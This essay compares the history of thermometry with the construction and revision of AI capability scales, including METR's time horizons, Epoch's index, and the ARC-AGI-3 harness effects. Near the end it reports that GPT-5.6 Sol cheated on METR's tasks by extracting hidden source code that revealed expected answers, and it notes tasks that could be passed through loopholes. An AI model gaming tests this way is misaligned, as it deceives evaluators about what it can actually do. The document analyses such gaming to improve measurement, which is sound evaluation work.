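Realists have more often argued that measurements agree because the thing they measure is real. Isaac cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who in 1984 explained the agreement among the many ways of measuring Avogadro's constant by a common cause, the particles themselves. Applied to thermometry, the argument is that mercury rises, air expands, ice melts and skin feels warm together because one property affects them all. Agreement between unlike instruments is then evidence that such a property exists, and coherence does not justify beliefs by itself.

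This reading explains better than coherentism does why Gmelin needed a different kind of thermometer, not just more of the same kind. Suppose someone thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that two instruments respond to the same property. Their readings will agree nine times in ten if they do, and one time in ten by chance if they don't. After seeing them agree, the person should raise the odds to 9 to 4. A third instrument of the same design as the first would agree with it whether or not the first two respond to the same property, so its agreement hardly changes the odds.

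The argument has two limits. Its numbers depend on a prior judgement of how likely a common cause was, and that judgement depends on how many real properties there are for an instrument to find. Two instruments can also agree because they respond to different properties that rise and fall together. For example, if an experimenter only ever warms one-pound samples of water, a device that registers the total heat in a sample will agree almost perfectly with one that registers temperature. Their readings diverge when he compares a cup of water with a bathtub, or water with mercury. Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence when people have looked for situations in which the candidate properties would give different readings.

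The common-cause reading does not single out a scale for the realist either. The square of a temperature rises whenever the temperature does, so it explains every agreement between thermometers equally well. To choose between them, the realist has to add that the real property is the one with the simplest relations to other things, and simplicity is one of Chang's epistemic virtues. The two views may differ less about how thermometer makers should have worked than about how to describe their success.

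### Did the early makers have a concept of temperature?

The language of the time suggests that people were not yet measuring temperature in about 1600, though both sides talk as though they were. "Temperature" had long meant a mixture or balance, such as the blend of metals in bronze or the character of a climate. The Italian philosopher Bernardino Telesio argued in 1586 that heat and cold were two different things, not the ends of a single range. In the 1750s and 1760s, the *Pennsylvania Gazette* reported that the liquid in a thermometer had risen thirty degrees. It did not write of the temperature itself falling, or of the proper temperature for making cheese, until the 1780s.

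If early thermometer makers were recording the height of a liquid, with no single quantity in mind, then in the first stages of Chang's account they were not measuring temperature, even imperfectly. This is a problem for his account because a later stage counts as progress only if it serves some goal better than an earlier one, and the goal of measuring temperature came late. He can reply that concepts also change by iteration, as "atom" did, and that people already shared an older aim, to tell which of two things was hotter. But then the early progress was more modest than it appears in hindsight.

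A related problem is that the word "thermoscope" has been used in different senses. Boyle used it interchangeably with "thermometer" and "weather-glass", and Hooke applied it to instruments with scales. Chang's glossary defines a thermoscope as an instrument without numbers, but elsewhere he allows it numbers that show only order. Sherry, whose 2011 paper traces the distinction to Joseph Black, found this confusing. On the looser definition, one could argue that every thermometer before Thomson was a thermoscope, because nobody had yet defined equal degrees without relying on a particular substance.

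The dispute over terms stems from the question of when people had good reason to believe that differences between readings were meaningful. No single date seems right, because evidence that equal steps on the scale marked equal differences in temperature accumulated from De Luc's mixing experiments onwards. A sharp distinction between thermoscopes and thermometers hides this.

### Can psychology follow the same path?

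Psychologists and psychiatrists have taken up this history because they, too, use instruments without a settled theory of what the instruments measure. Kenneth Kendler, an American psychiatrist, invited Chang to a conference on psychiatry and philosophy, and Chang's chapter *Epistemic iteration and natural kinds* (2017) is part of the same exchange. Chang says on The HPS Podcast that Kendler and others despaired because the categories in their diagnostic manual changed from one edition to the next. They wondered whether this meant they weren't talking about anything real. They also feared getting stuck with a stable classification that wasn't the best available.

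Chang told psychiatrists that shifting categories are acceptable if they manage the shifts iteratively, and that a stable set of categories has value even if a better one exists. However, stability can have causes unrelated to the illnesses, since clinicians who learn the same manual will tend to make the same diagnoses. Regnault's standard was more demanding, because he varied the construction of his thermometers to see whether they would still agree.

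The dispute is sharper over numbers. A questionnaire can rank people by anxiety, but it doesn't follow that the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argues that whether an attribute has quantitative structure is an empirical question, which psychologists must answer before claiming to measure the attribute. He is a stronger realist than Isaac, since he holds that attributes either really are quantitative or really are not. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* record that he accepts some choice in the numbers, because more than one structure on the real numbers satisfies the axioms of addition.

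Success for Michell would be a test of those axioms that the attribute could have failed. Such tests exist for attributes that nobody can lay end to end. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement, which looks at how two factors jointly affect the order of some outcome. Suppose that a person's ability a and the easiness x of a task combine by addition to determine performance. If a person with ability a₂ on task x₁ does at least as well as one with ability a₁ on task x₂, and a₃ on x₂ does at least as well as a₂ on x₃, then

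a₂ + x₁ ≥ a₁ + x₂ and a₃ + x₂ ≥ a₂ + x₃.

Adding these and cancelling gives

a₃ + x₁ ≥ a₁ + x₃.

So a₃ on x₁ must do at least as well as a₁ on x₃. An experimenter can check this prediction using order alone. If it fails for reasons other than chance, the two factors do not add, however their scales are stretched or squeezed. The order of combined effects can thus reveal whether equal steps exist for each factor, which the order of hot and cold bodies alone could never do for temperature.

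Thermometry did not meet Michell's requirement in advance. Fahrenheit and Celsius marked equal degrees without having shown that temperature had equal steps, and later experimenters needed thermometers to investigate whether it did. This history counts against Michell if he means that nobody should use a number until the structure it assumes has passed a test, but not if he means only that nobody should claim equal intervals until then. The disagreement between mercury and alcohol thermometers shows why that second, narrower warning is useful.

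Sherry answers Michell with the case of Black, contending that the way temperature became quantitative is a better model for mental attributes than formal measurement theory. By his standard, psychologists would succeed if, as Black did for temperature, they found a well-supported connection between the attribute and something else they could measure, in which equal differences in the attribute played a role. Laura Bringmann and Markus Eronen, in *Heating up the measurement debate* (2016), also turn to temperature. On their view, psychologists can develop their instruments and theories together, using each to correct the other, and they succeed by gradually improving the fit between the two. This is close to Chang's position and has the same weakness. Psychologists can begin without proof, but they have no way to tell from this account whether they are repeating Regnault's success or Wedgwood's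 failure.

Günter Trendler is much less hopeful. In *Measurement Theory, Psychology and the Revolution That Cannot Happen* (2009), he argues that physicists could discover quantitative laws because they could manipulate things and shut out disturbances, and that psychologists cannot do this well enough with mental attributes. He thinks an experimenter must be able to produce a chosen level of the attribute and hold it steady while varying something else. Thermometer makers could do that. They melted fresh ice whenever they wanted, and when cool mercury in the stem disturbed their readings, they built a taller pot. A psychologist who gives someone a memory test cannot return the person to their earlier state, because taking the test may have changed the memory.

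Colour vision shows what psychologists can achieve with this sort of control, and its limits. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz and others asked people to adjust mixtures of light until two patches looked the same, then used the matches to work out how sensitive the eye's receptors are to each wavelength. Isaac points out that twentieth-century physiologists obtained very similar sensitivity curves by shining light of a single wavelength on retinal tissue, including that of cows, and recording how fast the nerves fired. Few measurements in psychology have had such an independent check. But the observers only had to judge whether two patches matched, and the numbers came from the wavelength and intensity of the light, which physicists already knew how to measure. When a person rates her anxiety at 7 out of 10, the number isn't based on a physical scale of this kind.

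## How AI capability scales were built and revised, 2025 to 2026

Most scores on tests of artificial intelligence (AI) are the percentage of tasks that a system got right, so they have the same weakness as ratings of anxiety, which also aren't based on a physical scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots, range from multiple-choice questions to software projects that would take an engineer a day or more.

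A language model only produces text, so testers must connect it to other software before it can repair a program or explore a game. This software, called the harness, feeds the model its tasks and gives it tools and memory. The choice of harness can greatly change the score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle environments, with one harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one.

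A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark and can't directly compare the new results with older ones. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. The exam is clearly harder than an older one called MMLU, but nobody can tell from the scores how much harder. In Stevens's terms, raw scores form an ordinal scale with a maximum of 100%.

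In 2025 several groups tried to build scales that continue beyond the end of any one benchmark. They relied on a link function, an assumed curve that turns the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty into a probability of success. The usual choice is the logistic curve,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the size of the gap. When ability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the system succeeds half the time. At x = 2 it succeeds 88% of the time, and at x = 4, 98%. The curve flattens near the top, so a large gain in ability can produce a very small gain in score.

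### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly from software work. One of the shortest, picking out the file of commands from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster, takes about eight hours.

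METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks. They spent 2,529 hours on over 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no timings for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

These rules affect the measured times. In a METR note of January 2026, one of the paper's main authors calculated that using the ordinary average would have made them about 25% longer. METR also left out failed attempts, which made up almost half of the total on all but the shortest tasks, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up on a task after six hours, it may well take longer than that, so counting such failures would also have made the measured times longer.

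Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. METR fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Suppose a system completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of 4-hour tasks.

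1. Convert both percentages to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which reverses the logistic curve. They become 1.39 and −0.85.
2. Going from 15 minutes to 4 hours takes four doublings. The log odds fall by about 2.23 over that distance, or 0.56 per doubling.
3. The log odds reach 0, which means 50% success, after 1.39 / 0.56, or about 2.5 doublings. Starting from 15 minutes, this gives a time horizon of about 84 minutes.

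The same curve predicts that the system will complete 57% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio for real models. With tasks of many lengths, no curve of this kind passes through every success rate, so a computer finds the best fit.

On this measure, GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single horizon, because a sample of tasks that were unusually easy for AI would raise all the models' horizons together and leave the rate much the same.

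The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an AI system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current estimates, notes that AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

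The calculation also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose by almost the same amount with each doubling. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the fast growth from GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour.

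### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, released its Capabilities Index in October 2025. The index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks and does not use human times. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D, it assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)).

A computer estimates C for every model and D and α for every benchmark together. Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, but the calculation can still compare two models with no benchmarks in common, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

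These are the scores the formula predicts for two invented models if α is 0.1 for every benchmark.

| | D = 90 | D = 120 | D = 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with C = 130 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Model with C = 150 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 73.1% |

The models are 20 points apart on the index. Their scores differ by 46 percentage points on the hardest benchmark, but by less than 2 on the easiest, which both have saturated.

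Benchmark scores cannot determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the differences between them unchanged, and doubling every C and D while halving every α gives the same predictions. Epoch therefore fixed the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Because Epoch estimates all the scores together, new data can shift the scores of old models. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3, and a later table gave it 142.7. A point on the index has no meaning in human terms. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon among the models METR has tested.

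### Eighteen scales instead of one

A single number cannot show that a model reasons well but knows little chemistry. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated tasks on 18 separate scales, for demands such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. *General scales unlock AI evaluation* appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. Each scale has a rubric that describes what a task at each level requires, starting from level 0 for no demand. The researchers had a language model apply the rubrics to more than 16,000 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, then tested 15 language models on the same questions.

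A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which a curve fitted to its results gives a 50% success rate. If a model solves 80% of logical reasoning questions at level 3 and 35% at level 4, a logistic curve through those points crosses 50% at about 3.7, so its ability in logical reasoning is about 3.7. Because the wording of the rubric sets the levels, testing another model does not change the scores of earlier ones, whereas on Epoch's index it can. But placing a model at 3.7 treats the step from level 3 to level 4 as a distance, while the rubric establishes only that level 4 is more demanding.

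The researchers also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. Their predictions were correct about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o, and were more accurate than those of methods that used the question's text directly, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The 88% is less impressive for a strong model than it sounds, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success is right 80% of the time. The results on unfamiliar tasks are better evidence that the scales describe something general.

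### METR changes its tasks

By the end of 2025, METR's suite had too few long tasks for the newest models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR had also found tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and some that a model could pass by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work.

In January 2026 METR (2026) announced version 1.1 of the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and had estimated the rest, so the evidence was weakest at the long end of the scale, which METR most needed to extend.

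METR recomputed the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Of the others, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. These are six of the results, in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | Suite 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
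| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes are within the old confidence intervals, but the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 89 times as long on the new one, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to use the old values for pre-2023 models to calculate it.

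METR had replaced its testing software at the same time, so it ran several models on the same tasks with both the old and new software. It concluded that most of the changes came from the tasks and from chance, and only a small share from the software. It thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and called the new suite an improvement "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". Anyone comparing a horizon from 2025 with one from 2026 therefore needs to check which suite each came from. One of the explanations on METR's web page still gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the old suite's value.

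### The March correction and the 16-hour ceiling

The next fault was in the curve fitting. METR had made a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme when there is little data, and corrected it in March 2026. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The test results were still valid, so METR could recalculate old horizons without running the models again.

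Such a mistake could raise the invented system's 50% horizon from 84 minutes to just over 100, if a penalty made its curve 10% less steep but left it passing through 80% at 15 minutes. The effect is larger for a system that succeeds on most of the suite, because few tasks are hard enough to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. METR also concluded that its results became more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models approached the top of the suite.

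Adding tasks had solved this only briefly. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already described suite 1.1 as "nearly saturated". On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its web page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The formula can still produce a horizon of 40 hours, but METR has too few tasks of that length to check it.

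### Epoch repairs FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems, is one of the benchmarks used in the Capabilities Index. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest level, Tier 4, started with 50 problems and now has 43.

Errors like these matter more as models improve, because a model that cannot solve a problem will fail it whether or not the stored answer is right. If a tenth of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician scores 90%, and a fit like that of the Capabilities Index will overestimate the benchmark's difficulty because of the missing 10%.

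Removing problems also changes the scores of unchanged models. A model that solved 20 of the original 50 problems scored 40%, but it would score 46.5% if all 20 remained in the set of 43. When only the stored answer was wrong, Epoch can regrade old attempts, but when it has rewritten the problem, the model has to attempt the new version. Scores from before and after the repair are therefore comparable only for models with results on the corrected problems.

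### What METR says about its limits

METR's January note lists many reasons for caution. The confidence intervals had usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and were wider for the newest models. The note says it was unclear whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was three and a half hours or six and a half. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the errors tend to affect all models alike, but the note says there is little sense in caring whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

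The horizon also depends on the type of work. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Growth rates vary too. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

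METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier ones. People who know a project well are also much faster than METR's testers. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to solve problems from METR's own software. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

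Some jobs are worth handing over only to a system that succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR cannot measure horizons at success rates that high. The note estimates that METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score 98% at every length, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

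Very long horizons are also hard to interpret, because people usually work with others on projects that last months, but METR's tasks involve no collaboration. According to the note, a three-year horizon could mean that a system can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks that could distinguish between these meanings.

### The update of November 2026

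METR released new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added some tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite and others that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account in The Information that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

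The results were different on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A computer cannot check this kind of work, or much of what researchers do, such as deciding what to study next.

Naam argues from data OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI that benchmark horizons far overstate the length of tasks models can handle in real work. After adjusting for unclear instructions and broken tools, he calculates that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and around 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

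Part of this gap comes from a difference in the human standard. Staff at these companies know their own projects, so their times should be compared with those of the maintainers in METR's experiment, who were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. Dividing 33 by those figures leaves a gap of a factor of about 2 to 7. Naam used the rule of five points per doubling to infer his METR estimates from the models' scores on capability indexes, rather than taking them from METR's tests. Some of the remaining gap may come from extending that rule to models stronger than those it was based on.

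## Which steps of the thermometer's history carry over to AI

METR's scale gives AI systems far longer horizons than Naam calculates from real work, and there is no agreed way to tell how much of the gap is error. Thermometer makers had a milder form of this problem when mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings between the fixed points. Several people who work on AI evaluation have noticed the similarity and drawn different lessons from it.

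### Three published comparisons

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, use temperature to argue that researchers should refine what they measure and how they measure it together. In their short account, people looked for a reliable fluid because their thermometers disagreed, then learned more about temperature by trying to calibrate them. The paper argues that AI evaluation should work the same way. For example, if monitoring after release shows that a system writes working code which users often misunderstand and misapply, researchers could add readability tests to those they run before release.

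The general lesson fits what Regnault, Joule and Thomson did, but the details fit less well. Weidinger and colleagues link Celsius to changes of state, Fahrenheit to the human body and Kelvin to quantum mechanics, as if each scale had revealed a different side of temperature. But Thomson based the Kelvin scale on heat engines half a century before quantum theory, and Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero and the size of their degree, so simple arithmetic converts one to the other. No such formula converts a score for working code into a score for readable code.

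In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, from January 2026, the host Daniel Filan drew a different lesson. He and David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of its time horizon paper, were discussing whether to test AI on simple, isolated skills or on realistic tasks that mix many skills. Filan had been reading Chang's first chapter and recounted its explanation that steam keeps a steady temperature because ordinary air is full of dust. Though he said he might just have liked the book, he wondered whether AI capabilities are similar, with many messy details adding up to smooth regularities like METR's trend.

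Rein replied with a simple model, which Toby Ord had tested on METR's data. Suppose that for each minute a task takes a human, an AI system has the same small chance λ of making a fatal mistake. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then e^(−λt). It succeeds half the time when t = 0.693/λ and 80% of the time when t = 0.223/λ, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR finds a ratio of between a fifth and a sixth, so the simplest version of the model doesn't fit the data. Rein said that METR's logistic curve had fitted better, perhaps because the suite mixes different kinds of task. A mixture would lower the ratio, because the most error-prone tasks cause failures even when they are short.

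Dust kept steam at a steady temperature because condensation on it corrected any slight cooling, so the exact amount of dust hardly mattered. METR's time horizon, by contrast, does depend on the mix of tasks, since METR found far shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight than for software work. Its smooth trend may be only an average over many tasks, and that average would shift if the tasks changed.

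In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) cite Chang for the view that people invented temperature as a construct. They argue that many scales depend more on consensus than on ground truth. They conclude that researchers may choose a familiar reference for AI too, and choose the world's human population. They reject a scale based on a population of AI models as "very volatile", because AI changes so fast.

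They start from the 18 scales of Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, whose rubrics put tasks in order of demand without establishing that the levels are evenly spaced. To space them, Romero and colleagues use the share p of the world's people who would succeed at a task, and set its level at

L = −log_B(p).

If the base B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. B is estimated separately for each scale.

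Nobody has given these tasks to a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues therefore took results from school tests such as PISA and from open tests of reasoning, and asked a language model to estimate how the whole world would have done. To check the method, they had the model predict a whole sample's results from those of one group within it. The best versions made small errors and mostly kept the tasks in the right order. This check is good evidence about the kinds of people who took the tests, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

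### Fixed points

A fixed point for AI would be something testers could return to years later and trust to be the same. Epoch already uses two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, as fixed points.

A stored model has an advantage over melting ice because it is a file of numbers, which laboratories can copy exactly and compare digit by digit. This removes the main objection to the Royal Society's single standard thermometer of 1663. But testers can store a model only if its developer releases the file. They reach many leading models through the developer's servers, where the developer can change or withdraw them. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sees this as a general difficulty. Repeated measurements of something that has not changed should agree, but AI systems can change internally in ways that testers cannot observe.

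Testers could check a frozen model by running it on the same tasks every year with the same harness, as experimenters checked a sealed tube by putting it back into melting ice. The ice and the tube could both change, but a frozen model's file cannot. If its scores differ by more than chance would produce, something must have changed in the harness, the settings or the scoring. A frozen model is therefore a good way to test the rest of the apparatus. METR did something similar when it ran several models with both its old and new software.

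A frozen model is useful as a reference only over a limited range of difficulty. Once it fails nearly all new tasks, testers can learn little from its score about how hard they are. Testers would have to keep adding newer reference models and linking each to the one before, so errors could build up.

Human working time could also serve as an anchor. METR could check whether a "two-hour task" stays constant by hiring new people with the same background and timing them on it. Averaging keeps chance differences between people manageable. If individual times typically differ from the average by a factor of 2, the geometric mean of four people's times will typically be off by a factor of about 1.4, and the geometric mean of 16 people's times by about 1.2.

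Larger samples do not help if the kind of person changes. Contractors took many times as long as maintainers on the same problems, so a task's length depends heavily on whom METR hires. Thermometer makers gave up blood heat as too variable, even though it differs by only a degree or so between healthy people. METR would also have to keep the permitted tools the same from year to year, because a programmer with an AI assistant might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes.

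Filan raised a subtler problem with using time to measure difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes about as long as solving an easy differential equation, for people who can do each, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure as far as possible. He said AI systems could already answer questions that very few people can, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight.

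Two scales based on human performance can therefore put the same tasks in different orders. METR would give the multiplication and the equation about the same length, while Romero and colleagues would put the equation at a much higher level. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers differed in the size of the steps between the fixed points, but they ranked every bath in the same order.

### Comparability and the harness

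Regnault varied features of a thermometer that should not affect its reading. In AI testing, the harness is an obvious feature to vary in the same way.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from ARC Prize's tests of Astra in two harnesses, each at six settings for how much the model reasons. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows long.

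| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's scores vary across reasoning settings by 45 points in the standard harness and by about 3 in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. The ranking of the settings also changes. No reasoning beats low reasoning by almost 18 points in the standard harness but comes last in the adapter, where the differences may be due to chance.

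Regnault would have concluded that ARC-AGI-3 scores are not comparable unless testers specify the harness. His test would not have shown which harness gives the better measurement, but it does rule out a widely reported comparison between Astra's 99.9% in the adapter and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored in the standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

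A table of corrections, like the Royal Society's for air pressure, would solve the problem if changing the harness affected every model by the same amount. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed the history. This is a gain of 1.4 in log odds, the units in which Epoch's index compares scores. Astra's gain at maximum reasoning, from 62.7% to 98.6%, is 3.7. The two comparisons used different games and slightly different harnesses, so they are only weak evidence that no single correction would work for both models.

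OpenAI argues that a test rarely measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and they do so in its products, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. If testers are measuring the harness along with the model, then Astra with only its notes and Astra with its reasoning preserved are different systems, and their scores can differ without conflicting, just as two baths can have different temperatures.

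ARC Prize also defends having two harnesses. It uses the standard one to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It now publishes both results with labels.

This defence is sound, but anyone who accepts it has to name the harness whenever they say what a model can do, much as Bridgman would have named the thermometric fluid. They also still need a test of comparability. For example, two teams could independently write harnesses that both preserve reasoning and condense the history. If Astra's scores differed greatly between them, nobody could explain the difference by saying that one harness gave Astra a memory and the other didn't.

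### What counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

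| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

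A change in scoring has such a large effect because the horizon depends exponentially on the log odds of success. Suppose a model's log odds fall by 0.56 with each doubling of task length, as they did for the invented system with a horizon of 84 minutes. If the model completes 60% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is about 13 hours. If a more generous scoring rule raises that to 85%, its horizon is about 69 hours, and METR has few tasks of that length to check the result against.

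These readings are not comparable by Regnault's standard. However, the kind of glass in a thermometer should make no difference to the temperature, whereas scoring cheating requires somebody to decide whether exploiting a loophole counts as completing a task. De Luc had to make the same kind of decision about which behaviour of water was true boiling.

METR settles the question by convention with its usual rule, as the Royal Society's committee did when it told makers to put the bulb in steam. The committee's thermometers then agreed to within a fraction of a degree, but METR's interval under that rule still runs from 5 to 40 hours. METR also suspects that the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. A fair test of comparability would vary the wording and keep the scoring rule fixed.

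METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities partly from evidence outside its own scale. It believed the model was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. This is a sensible use of mutual grounding, though it is only as reliable as the agreement between benchmarks.

### Do different benchmarks agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested that agreement on 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure. Seventeen were for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were for aspects of safety such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They left out eight benchmarks that had saturated or had answer-format problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models using rank correlation, which is 1 if two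 benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other.

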